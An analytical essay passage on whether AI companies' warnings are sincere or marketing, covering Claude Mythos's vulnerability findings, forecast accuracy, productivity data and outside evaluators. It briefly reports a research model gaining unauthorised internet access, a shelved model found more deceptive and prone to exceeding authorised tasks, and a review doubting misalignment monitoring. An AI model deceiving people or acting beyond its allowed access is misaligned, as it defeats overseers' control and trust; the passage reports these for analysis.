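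The case that OpenAI's warnings were sincere is weaker for GPT-3 than for GPT-2. In 2020 OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 instead of publishing the model, and one of its reasons was that this made misuse easier to stop. That may well have been true, but by then restricting access also made OpenAI money.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's warning was much more specific than OpenAI's had been. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 7 April, says that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

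Anthropic gave Mythos to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their own programs before attackers had anything as good. For many other flaws, which had not yet been fixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. Once a flaw is fixed and Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that Anthropic had those details in April. Offering this check would have been foolish if Anthropic had been bluffing.

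The warning was also the launch of a product. On the same day, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) described Mythos to Amazon's cloud customers as a "fundamentally new model class". Altman's figure of $100 million matches the value of the free use Anthropic offered. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced, about five times the price of Anthropic's previous best model. A company short of computing power might also have welcomed a reason not to offer such an expensive model to everyone.

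Officials reacted at once. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest banks to the Treasury that same Tuesday. Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* reports that five chief executives attended the private meeting. The Bank of Canada met Canada's major banks that Friday, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting.

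Bessent and Powell acted before any independent test was public, though Anthropic had been discussing the model with American officials and may have shown them more than it had published. The government had no obvious wish to do the company a favour, since the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the two were fighting about it in court. That dispute also gave Anthropic a motive to look indispensable to national security. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out", which made it sound as if the government had taken part in the decision.

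Outside opinion divided quickly. The programmer Simon Willison, who had recommended Plamondon's chapter on evangelism in 2003, supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The security writer Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move", and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* he says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

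### What did outside testers find?

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the best early independent test. Mythos succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version finished the second simulation in three of ten attempts.

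By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, was doing about as well as Mythos on the network attack. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that both models had "substantially exceeded" the institute's estimate that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos was as capable as Anthropic had claimed on tests like these, but it was not the only model at that level for long.

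Mythos had a clearer advantage at finding and exploiting new flaws. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester, reports results from ExploitBench, a benchmark based on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Mythos fully took over the system for 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 did so for one or two. Anthropic supported the benchmark's development, which is a reason for some caution, but a gap that large would be difficult to produce by choosing questions that favored Mythos.

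Sceptics relied heavily on *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, a study by Stanislav Fort, whose company AISLE sells a competing security product. The study reports that small, cheap models "recovered much of the same analysis" when shown the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight models recognised the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. The models had also received the relevant code and hints about what to look for, which narrowed the search. When another company, Semgrep, told models only which file to search, none found either flaw.

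Fort made a narrower claim than many of the people who cited him. The Decoder's headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, for example, went further than the study. Schneier, who also used the study, is an adviser to AISLE, according to the essay on Mythos. Exaggerated debunking can attract readers and customers too.

The people who maintain software had less to gain from either story, and their experiences differed. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, which it then fixed. Two versions earlier, it had found fewer than a tenth as many with Anthropic's previous model. But Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a free program that an enormous number of devices use to transfer data, was less impressed. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) called Mythos an "amazingly successful marketing stunt" after it found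 only one flaw, which wasn't serious, when he had expected a long list.

Curl is unusually well tested, but it still had real flaws that Mythos missed. Fort wrote in a comment under the essay that AISLE had searched the corrected code afterwards and found six more vulnerabilities, so at least on curl a competitor did better.

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mythos had rated 6,202 flaws in free, publicly available software as serious. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real, of which 1,094 were serious. Mythos had therefore rated more than a third of the checked cases too high. If the rest are similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are real and serious. That estimate excludes flaws that partners found in their own products.

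Schneier thought there was "something fishy" about these figures because almost none of the flaws had been fixed. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic said that repairs take time, and that some volunteer maintainers had asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up. That is plausible, but outsiders couldn't check most of the flaws while the details were secret, and such secrecy protects a company from embarrassment as well as users from attackers.

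In November Anthropic's free scanning service sent the curl team 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all minor, and that another 36 were genuine bugs but not security problems. He thought the reports were good but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. Anthropic doesn't say which model the service uses, so this isn't necessarily a test of Mythos. Exaggerating the danger also fits both explanations, since it may come from a company that is being cautious or from one that also sells protection against the danger.

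### The attack on HAWK

The most convincing evidence of what Mythos could do involved a digital signature scheme called HAWK. A digital signature proves that a message came from the holder of a secret key. A large quantum computer could break most of the signature schemes in use today, so the US government has been choosing replacements. HAWK was a candidate, and experts had spent two years looking for weaknesses in it.

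*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published on 28 July 2026, describes an attack that Mythos found while working with one researcher. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, and the attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles an attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits to 64 therefore divides the work by 2^64, or about 18 billion billion.

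HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. They had no reason to give up years of work to improve Anthropic's reputation, and other cryptographers can check the mathematics. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so publishing the attack put no one at risk and may have prevented serious trouble later. It was also very good publicity. A company in Anthropic's position can expose a real weakness and advertise its model at the same time, and the HAWK case doesn't show which Anthropic cared about more.

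### When does caution cost more than it earns?

Actions can be better evidence of sincerity than statements, but only if an insincere company would lose money by taking them. Suppose that delaying a model costs its developer $300 million in sales and earns it a reputation for caution worth $50 million. A company that cares only about profit will release the model. A company that also cares about other people will wait if it expects the release to do them $1 billion of harm. But if the release would also bring $400 million in lawsuits and lost customers, even the first company will wait. A delay is therefore the strongest evidence of sincerity when the harm would fall on people who can't sue the company or stop buying from it.

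OpenAI's pause in autumn 2026 is a good test case. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Bareis's point that no company had paused was fair of 2023 but no longer holds. Eleven days without training is a setback for a company in a close race, and its competitors didn't stop. The new rules that followed keep models in training off the live internet and slow releases, so the setback continued after 1 October.

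OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for the pause. A model that escapes its restrictions could damage OpenAI's own computers or somebody else's, and either would be expensive. Customers and regulators want to see that a company can control what it builds. An eleven-day pause might also be worthwhile if it prevents a government from ordering a much longer one. OpenAI's action makes most sense if the company believed the danger was real, but it may have been worried mainly about the danger to itself.

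OpenAI also cancelled the October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

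This is weak advertising, because "our model deceives people and does things they didn't ask for" makes a model sound broken, whereas "our model can break into a bank" makes it sound powerful. But a broken model is also bad for business. A shop that lets an agent approve refunds won't want one that exceeds its authority, so OpenAI might have stopped GPT-6.1 for ordinary quality reasons rather than out of concern for humanity. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which limited the loss to a month or two of sales.

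Fear of lawsuits and unhappy customers explains both decisions fairly well, and so does sincere concern about harm to others. Promotion alone explains them poorly. The public record doesn't show how much each motive contributed.

### Which observations would settle it?

Several of the most often cited facts fit both explanations. A sincere company would restrict a dangerous model, brief governments, and sell the model once safeguards were in place, but so would a company trying to create scarcity. By October, security teams that passed Anthropic's checks could apply to use a newer version of Mythos. Anthropic had said it hoped to do this, but it is also consistent with Altman's joke.

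Other observations are more useful for judging whether a warning is promotion. An advertiser wants customers to think its product has no equal, but Anthropic said in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos. It also helps to know whether a company has published evidence against its own warning, as OpenAI did for GPT-2 in November 2019. Supporting a law that would cost the company money is better evidence of sincerity than signing a statement, unless the law would hurt smaller competitors more. A company that describes dangers only when they make its models sound impressive, and never mentions deception or unreliability, is probably advertising.

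Internal documents would help most, because they could show whether people inside a company expected the harm they warned about. Outside evaluators such as METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, see some material that the public doesn't, but they look for risks, not motives. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made a few private messages public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. That matches what he was writing in public, which is decent evidence that he believed it. But Musk had already compared AI to summoning a demon, and he became one of OpenAI's main early donors, so even this private warning was partly a pitch.

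## Have the promises about AI been too high or too low?

The motives behind a promise don't show whether it was accurate, so each promise has to be checked against what happened. Most forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do by 2026. Company leaders tended to be right about the direction of progress but expected it too soon. The grandest promises about the economy haven't come true so far, although some have deadlines that are still years away.

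### How to score a promise

Judging a promise requires six pieces of information: the exact words, the speaker, the date, the measure, the deadline and the outcome. It is best to settle the first five before looking at the outcome, because someone who already knows it can usually find a measure that supports the verdict they want.

Speakers who make promises about AI most often leave out how they will measure success. Suppose a vendor tells a shop in June that its AI agent will "handle your refund e-mails by Christmas". In December the agent answers 440 of the day's 500 e-mails without help, ten of them incorrectly. The vendor can cite the 88 per cent answered and say it kept its promise. The owner, who had expected to stop reading refund e-mails, still has 60 to answer and ten customers with the wrong refund. They could have avoided this dispute by defining "handle" in June.

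The exact wording of a forecast matters because people drop the hedges when they repeat it, and "may" becomes "will". The word "AI" is also too broad. Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, complains that it now covers mundane programs such as spam filters, the most advanced models, and systems that don't exist yet. A speaker can therefore cite the success of a spam filter as evidence for a forecast about superintelligence.

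Claims about what AI can already do should be judged separately from forecasts. Kevin Weil's post about ten Erdős problems was false when he wrote it in October 2025, but it would have been a good forecast for the following year.

### Six claims from AI companies

AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By 15 August 2026, its editors had settled five of the twelve predictions listed. One was a hit, the forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were misses, all made by people working at AI companies at the time. The table includes all four, so none was left out for being inconvenient.

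But loud forecasts are probably bolder than ordinary ones, so a list of them will contain more misses. The last two rows are quieter forecasts, picked because they had clear dates and came true. Adding them to the ledger's five raises the success rate from 20 per cent to 43 per cent (three out of seven), so the rate depends heavily on which forecasts are included. The six claims help show how forecasts go right or wrong, but they can't be used to estimate the success rate of forecasts in general.

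| Speaker and date | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, 2016 | AI will read scans better than radiologists, so stop training them | 2021 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, xAI, December 2024 | AI is increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Mostly missed |
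| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | AI will write 90 per cent of code | September 2025 | Missed, then nearly true at Anthropic |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Claude will find breakthrough solutions to problems that would take teams years | 2027 | Kept early, in mathematics |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, June 2025 | Systems that can work out new insights will probably arrive | 2026 | Kept |

AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, as Hinton forecast, but it didn't follow that hospitals would need fewer radiologists. 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), reports the economist Ilian Mihov's view that hospitals now need more of them, because a doctor with AI can get through far more images. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, reports that Hinton has admitted the mistake about jobs. Radiologists also do more than read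 scans, so a hospital that had taken his advice in 2016 would have been short of doctors even if his technical forecast had been perfect.

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* compares Musk's forecast, and a similar one by Amodei for 2026 or 2027, with a survey in which the average expert expected slower progress. Musk did not say how he would measure intelligence, and whether he was right depends on which tasks count, since a pocket calculator already surpasses every human at arithmetic. It is hard to find a reasonable set of tasks for which his forecast had come true by the end of 2025, because the best AI agents still failed that autumn at nearly all the ordinary freelance jobs researchers gave them.

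Altman's forecast about agents is harder to judge. He wrote only that they "may" materially change what companies produce, and many programmers were using agents every day by the end of 2025. But agents had changed little in most other jobs, and a material change in company output would have required changes beyond programming.

Amodei's forecast is the most instructive of the six. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, traces it to an interview in which he expected a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. Within twelve months, he said, AI might be writing essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to decide what a program should do. He didn't say whose code he meant, so Redwood Research charitably took him to mean Anthropic's and counted the lines that programmers had merged,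 meaning accepted into software that other people use.

Six months later Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. Only the top of that range matched his forecast of 90 per cent. Soon afterwards he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90 per cent of all Anthropic's code, Amodei answered that it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research, which had spoken privately to Anthropic staff, put the company's average nearer 50 per cent. Counting every small script that an AI writes and runs once would bring the figure closer to 90, but few listeners would have understood the forecast that way.

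Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 per cent of the new code the company merges (Ghosh, 2026, *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*). iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026) dates this figure to May 2026 and says the share was in single digits in February 2025. Amodei's forecast was therefore off by at least several months for his own company, and by more if he meant everybody's code. But anyone who dismissed it in March 2025 and expected, say, 30 per cent by the following spring was much further from the truth.

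Redwood Research also estimates how much the miss should count against Amodei. It reads his forecast as a 65 per cent chance of success within six months, and so a 35 per cent chance of failure. A sceptic who had put the chance of failure at 75 per cent would have given the actual outcome just over twice the probability Amodei did (0.75 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 2.1). Someone who had trusted both equally should now give the sceptic's view about twice as much weight as Amodei's, though one equally strong result in Amodei's favour would cancel that out. Redwood Research was more worried that he hadn't clearly admitted the miss.

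Writing code is also only part of the job. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, gives that 26 percent figure for September 2026, which is much lower than the figure for code. Amodei has also made a forecast about the whole job. Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* quotes him as saying in January 2026 that in six to twelve months models might do "most, maybe all of what software engineers do end-to-end". That window ends in January 2027.

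The two forecasts that came true are no more precise, but this matters less because the results cleared any reasonable threshold. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is a new insight on almost any definition. Anthropic's forecast appeared in a chart at the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it was plainly advertising. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis before the deadline year began. A breakthrough is unusually easy to recognise when it is a proof, and it would take much longer to agree that an AI system had made one in economics, for example.

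### Who expected too little?

The widest comparison of forecasts with results is *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. It covers the 18 months to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

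FrontierMath, the set of hard mathematics problems, produced the most lopsided result. In August 2025 Todd forecast that the best AI score would be 32 per cent by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030, and he was more optimistic than most of the other forecasters. The best score was already 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 per cent by September 2026. AI researchers were no better at forecasting progress on open problems. More than 1,000 of them answered a survey in December 2024, and their median date for AI solving something like a Millennium problem was about 2054. The Millennium problems are seven famous questions, including the Riemann hypothesis, with a million-dollar prize for each. Todd had given such a solution a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

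Revenue forecasts missed by less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue (the current rate of sales, projected over a year) of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extremely fast when it came out, put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's actual figure was about $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high.

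One measure, from METR, combines capability with reliability by estimating the longest task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Most forecasters expected this to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. That is impressive, but a one-in-five failure rate is still far too high for a business that wants to stop checking the AI's work.

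Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. They tend to follow a curve on which going from 2 to 4 per cent represents as much progress as going from 10 to 20, because both are doublings. A forecaster who expects every two-point gain to be followed by another two points will nearly always guess too low.

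One limit of Todd's analysis is that he chose some of the predictions after seeing the results, although the formal questions came from a forecasting panel. The conclusion also fits his March 2025 argument that AI might match people at most mental work by 2030, though he counts himself among those who expected too little. The errors aren't independent, either. If nearly everyone assumed that the fast trend would fade, that single mistake could make a dozen forecasts too low, and a dozen forecasts for the next 18 months might all be too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which everyone answered the same questions about 2025, which leaves less room to select predictions after the results are known.

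Todd's verdict on company leaders differs from the ledger's four misses mostly because the two score late forecasts differently. A forecast that comes true nine months late is a miss on the ledger, but Todd would consider it nearly right. He suggests that anyone who heard a leader say "six months" and assumed six to 18 would have done pretty well. Stretching Amodei's forecast about software engineers by up to the same factor gives a date between July 2026 and January 2029. Even the later date is soon, but a company deciding whether to hire trainees would treat the two dates very differently.

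### From six projects to 99

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can do ordinary paid work, which mathematics problems and revenue do little to measure. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

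In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on six of the projects, or 2.5 per cent. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded on about 99, or 41.3 per cent. Anthropic sells the model, and the result is for a high-effort setting. In Anthropic's table, its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about half as high. Even so, the best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

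Fable still fell short of the professional on about 141 of the 240 projects, and a client doesn't know beforehand which ones those will be. Suppose a client can pay a freelancer $200 for a job, or first spend $10 on an agent and $30 on checking its work, and hire the freelancer only if the result is poor. With a 2.5 per cent success rate, trying the agent first raises the average cost to $235. With 41.3 per cent it lowers the cost to about $157. The two options cost the same at 20 per cent. (This assumes that the check catches every bad result and that delay costs nothing.)

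The improvement from 2.5 to 20 per cent would have been worth nothing to this client, but beyond 20 per cent, each extra percentage point saves $2 a job. So a capability can improve very fast for a year without affecting the economy, and then start to matter within a few months.

### More code, but not much more software

The economic effects of AI should appear first in programming, because programmers adopted it early and keep detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used records of more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and data on when each used AI tools. They matched programmers who had adopted a tool with similar ones who hadn't, and compared how their work changed.

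Each generation of AI coding tools increased the number of commits, or saved changes to code. Commits rose 40 per cent with tools that complete a line as the programmer types, 140 per cent when programmers also had interactive agents, and 180 per cent with agents that work on their own. But the gains shrank at each later stage of getting software to users. According to MIT Sloan, programmers with AI started 50 per cent more projects but put out only 30 per cent more releases, the finished versions that users can install. In four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use.

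They attribute the pattern to weak links, the steps that people still do at the old speed. For example, a release might take 50 hours, with 18 spent writing code and 32 spent planning, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast (a 180 per cent gain), the 18 hours fall to about six and a half. The whole release then takes about 38 hours, so the team can put out 30 per cent more releases. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the other 32 hours would limit the gain to 56 per cent.

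These numbers are only an illustration, but Demirer and colleagues estimated how easily AI can replace human effort along this chain, and found an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. At zero, more AI would achieve nothing without proportionately more human work, and at one or above, it could make up for much of the missing human work. At 0.25, the human steps hold back almost all of the gain. An evangelist who says that AI nearly triples coding activity is quoting the study correctly, but a manager who therefore expects nearly three times as much software will be disappointed. The lack of additional app users suggests that even the extra releases weren't worth much to anyone.

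### What has AI done for productivity?

The largest promises about AI concern productivity, which is what an economy produces per hour of work. The Harvard economist Jason Furman told 冯 in an interview that he expects American productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 to about 2.5 per cent a year, while some people in Silicon Valley hope for 10 per cent. Output per hour doubles in 28 years at 2.5 per cent growth and in a little over seven years at 10 per cent.

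So far even the smaller change is hard to see. Furman thought AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Mihov, in the same article, saw no AI miracle in the figures for 2024 and 2025 and thought 2026 looked worse. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by Federal Reserve economists, also found small effects. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, it noted, and the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes older than generative AI. In November Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

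AI has affected the economy much more clearly through spending. American investment in data centres and their equipment is now about $840 billion a year. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the building boom had raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent. The effect is small because about three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imports. Including the effect of the rise in share prices that accompanied the boom brings the estimate to about 0.6 per cent. Furman warns that this is the result of one model, and it leaves out any productivity gains.

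Neither part of that 0.6 per cent depends on AI having been useful yet. Builders earn money from a data centre before anyone runs a model in it, and shareholders feel richer because they expect profits later. Van Lente and the other sociologists of expectations would recognise this as a promise that is already changing what people do. If the building and the share gains both disappeared, Furman's model suggests that growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year.

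### Do organisations set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think we should expect the gap between capability and economic results. They see AI as a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this limits AI's effects on society more than capability does. In their example, AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years, so the next question is how to make trials quicker without making them less safe.

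The argument extends one that Narayanan and Kapoor made in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. The coding study supports them, because better tools kept increasing the amount of code while releases lagged far behind. So does Furman's impression that perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to use AI and gained a lot from it. Those firms can buy the same models as everyone else, so the difference must come largely from how they use them.

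A firm may instead keep its old procedures because it has sensibly concluded that it can't yet trust AI to do the work reliably, in which case the bottleneck is the technology rather than the organisation. Kapoor and colleagues partly accept this explanation. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify, such as proofs and programs with tests, and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

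The two explanations lead to different predictions. If organisations are the main obstacle, a firm that reorganises its work should gain a lot even with last year's model. If reliability is the main obstacle, firms that change nothing should see gains soon after a better model comes out. Nobody seems to have tested these predictions against each other on a large scale. Kapoor and colleagues announced their argument together with a new research organisation devoted to these bottlenecks, so they have a stake in the first explanation, but they also plan open-ended tests that could count against it.

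### Do the lessons from missiles and genomics hold?

Under MacKenzie's certainty trough, we would expect the most confidence among people who are committed to a technology but do not produce the knowledge about it. In Todd's ranking, company leaders were the most confident about AI's progress and also came closest to being right. This does not contradict the trough, which describes how much people doubt rather than whether they should. A chief executive who relies on other people's test results is a good candidate for its lowest point, where doubt is least. Superforecasters, who have no stake in AI, were more doubtful, as MacKenzie would predict, and their forecasts were less accurate.

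None of these scorings separates the engineers who test the models from their executives, so they don't show whether the engineers are more doubtful. The other evidence is scattered and mixed. Redwood Research's estimate of 50 per cent drew partly on Anthropic staff, which suggests that people close to the code were more cautious than Amodei. But another employee told a conference that AI wrote 90 per cent of the company's code, a claim Redwood Research considers plainly false. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) criticizes some researchers for crediting AI systems with understanding or even sentience on poor evidence, so technical work evidently doesn't guarantee doubt. People who expect fast progress may also be more likely to join an AI company, which could make insiders optimistic about the future even when they are well aware of today's failures.

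The idea that early promises overshoot doesn't fit AI capability well. David White's prediction about trials of pig organs was off by almost thirty years, while most of the AI leaders' errors that can be dated so far are about a year. Even the date for human-level reasoning that von der Leyen borrowed held up better than her critics expected. AI leaders had seen models that the public hadn't, and much of the progress depended on computing power they had already ordered, whereas White had to wait to see how monkeys' immune systems responded. The promises also brought in the money that paid for the computing power, so they helped bring about the progress they predicted, as Moore's law did.

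On reliability and economic effects, AI looks much more like genomics. Reading a genome became far cheaper, yet doctors still treat most diabetes patients without considering their DNA. Programmers with AI write far more code, but app users haven't noticed. Copilot fell short of Australian officials' expectations, and the programmers METR studied in early 2025 misjudged how much AI was helping them. In both fields, people who saw the technical results expected practical results sooner than they came.

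It is still too early to call the economic promises broken. Critics who dismissed gene therapy in 2010 judged it too soon, and the most capable AI models have been on sale for only a few months. The promise of 10 per cent annual growth will be easy to test. If that growth began in 2027, an hour of American work would produce 46 per cent more by the end of 2030, compared with about 10 per cent more under Furman's forecast. A gap that wide would show up in ordinary statistics, however AI was defined.

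## Who checks what AI companies claim?

A firm choosing an AI product can ask an industry analyst, such as one at Gartner, or read the findings of outside evaluators to whom AI companies have given access. Regulators and courts punish some false claims, usually after people have acted on them. Statistics will eventually show how AI has affected economic growth, but too late for a firm choosing a product this month. Companies are also franker in some of their published documents than in their advertising, though far fewer people read those documents.

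### Industry analysts

Pollock and Williams argue that analysts have curbed some hype. They count more than 1,000 analyst firms in a market worth $10 billion. Gartner, Forrester and IDC have over half of that market. Most of their income comes from helping technology buyers, so vendors have hired specialists to influence what the buyers hear. These specialists work in analyst relations, a branch of public relations, and coach a company's staff on how to talk to analysts. About 10,000 people now do this full-time or part-time.

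Vendors present their products and plans to analysts in briefings, where the analysts ask for evidence. Pollock and Williams follow Juvo, a start-up founded by Steve Polsky in 2014. Juvo wanted to use records of prepaid phone top-ups to give people without much banking history a financial identity, and projected that this could add $250 billion to the world economy. Its early briefings went poorly because it didn't fit any category analysts used. It could have been classed as a credit-scoring firm, a supplier of financial software or a mobile data company. Juvo hired analyst relations specialists, who helped it present itself as "Financial Identity as a Service". Analysts adopted the new category, *Forbes* ran an article on it, and large firms including Mastercard began to help build the market.

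Categories matter because analysts rank products within them, and a vendor with no category is left out. Gartner's Magic Quadrant, for example, charts the vendors in a category by their vision and their ability to carry it out. A purchasing manager may invite only the vendors in the top quadrant to bid, and can use the chart to defend the choice to the board if the product later disappoints.

According to Pollock and Williams, vendors learn from briefing analysts to drop or moderate claims they can't support. This is believable, since analysts also talk to a vendor's competitors and customers. But the Juvo story mainly shows how a company improved its description. The new label didn't change Juvo's phone records, and it isn't evidence that people with a Juvo identity repaid their loans. An analyst who asks good questions about an AI agent still won't learn its failure rate unless somebody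 has measured it.

Analysts sometimes criticise AI vendors harshly. In June 2025 Gartner accused many of "agent washing", or relabelling chatbots and older automation as AI agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors selling agents were genuine. It also predicted that companies would cancel more than 40 per cent of their agent projects by the end of 2027. Gartner sells advice on choosing vendors, so it could gain business from these warnings.

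Vendors buy research and advice from the analysts who rank them, and pay for the right to distribute a flattering chart, which raises concerns about bias. Gartner denies that these payments affect its rankings. Two vendors unhappy with their positions sued it, ZL Technologies in 2009 and NetScout in 2014, and NetScout alleged that Gartner favoured vendors who paid. Gartner won both cases, largely because the courts treated its rankings as opinions, so neither case established whether the rankings were accurate.

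A ranking can favour clients even if every analyst is honest. If one vendor buys 20 hours of an analyst's advice a year and its rival gets a single free briefing, the analyst will understand the first product much better and may rank it higher for that reason. Researchers could test for this by checking whether vendors rise in the rankings after they become clients, and whether their customers then report fewer failures. If the vendors rise but the failures don't fall, the conflict of interest is having more effect than any pressure analysts put on vendors to improve.

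### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Evaluators can see much more than analysts when a company gives them its internal data. The best example is METR's work on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers models that existed by mid-July. Anthropic argued in the report that neither misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) nor AI that automates AI research was likely to cause a catastrophe.

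Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of the first argument in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

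This endorsement will become outdated as the models improve, because it is based on what they couldn't do in July. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

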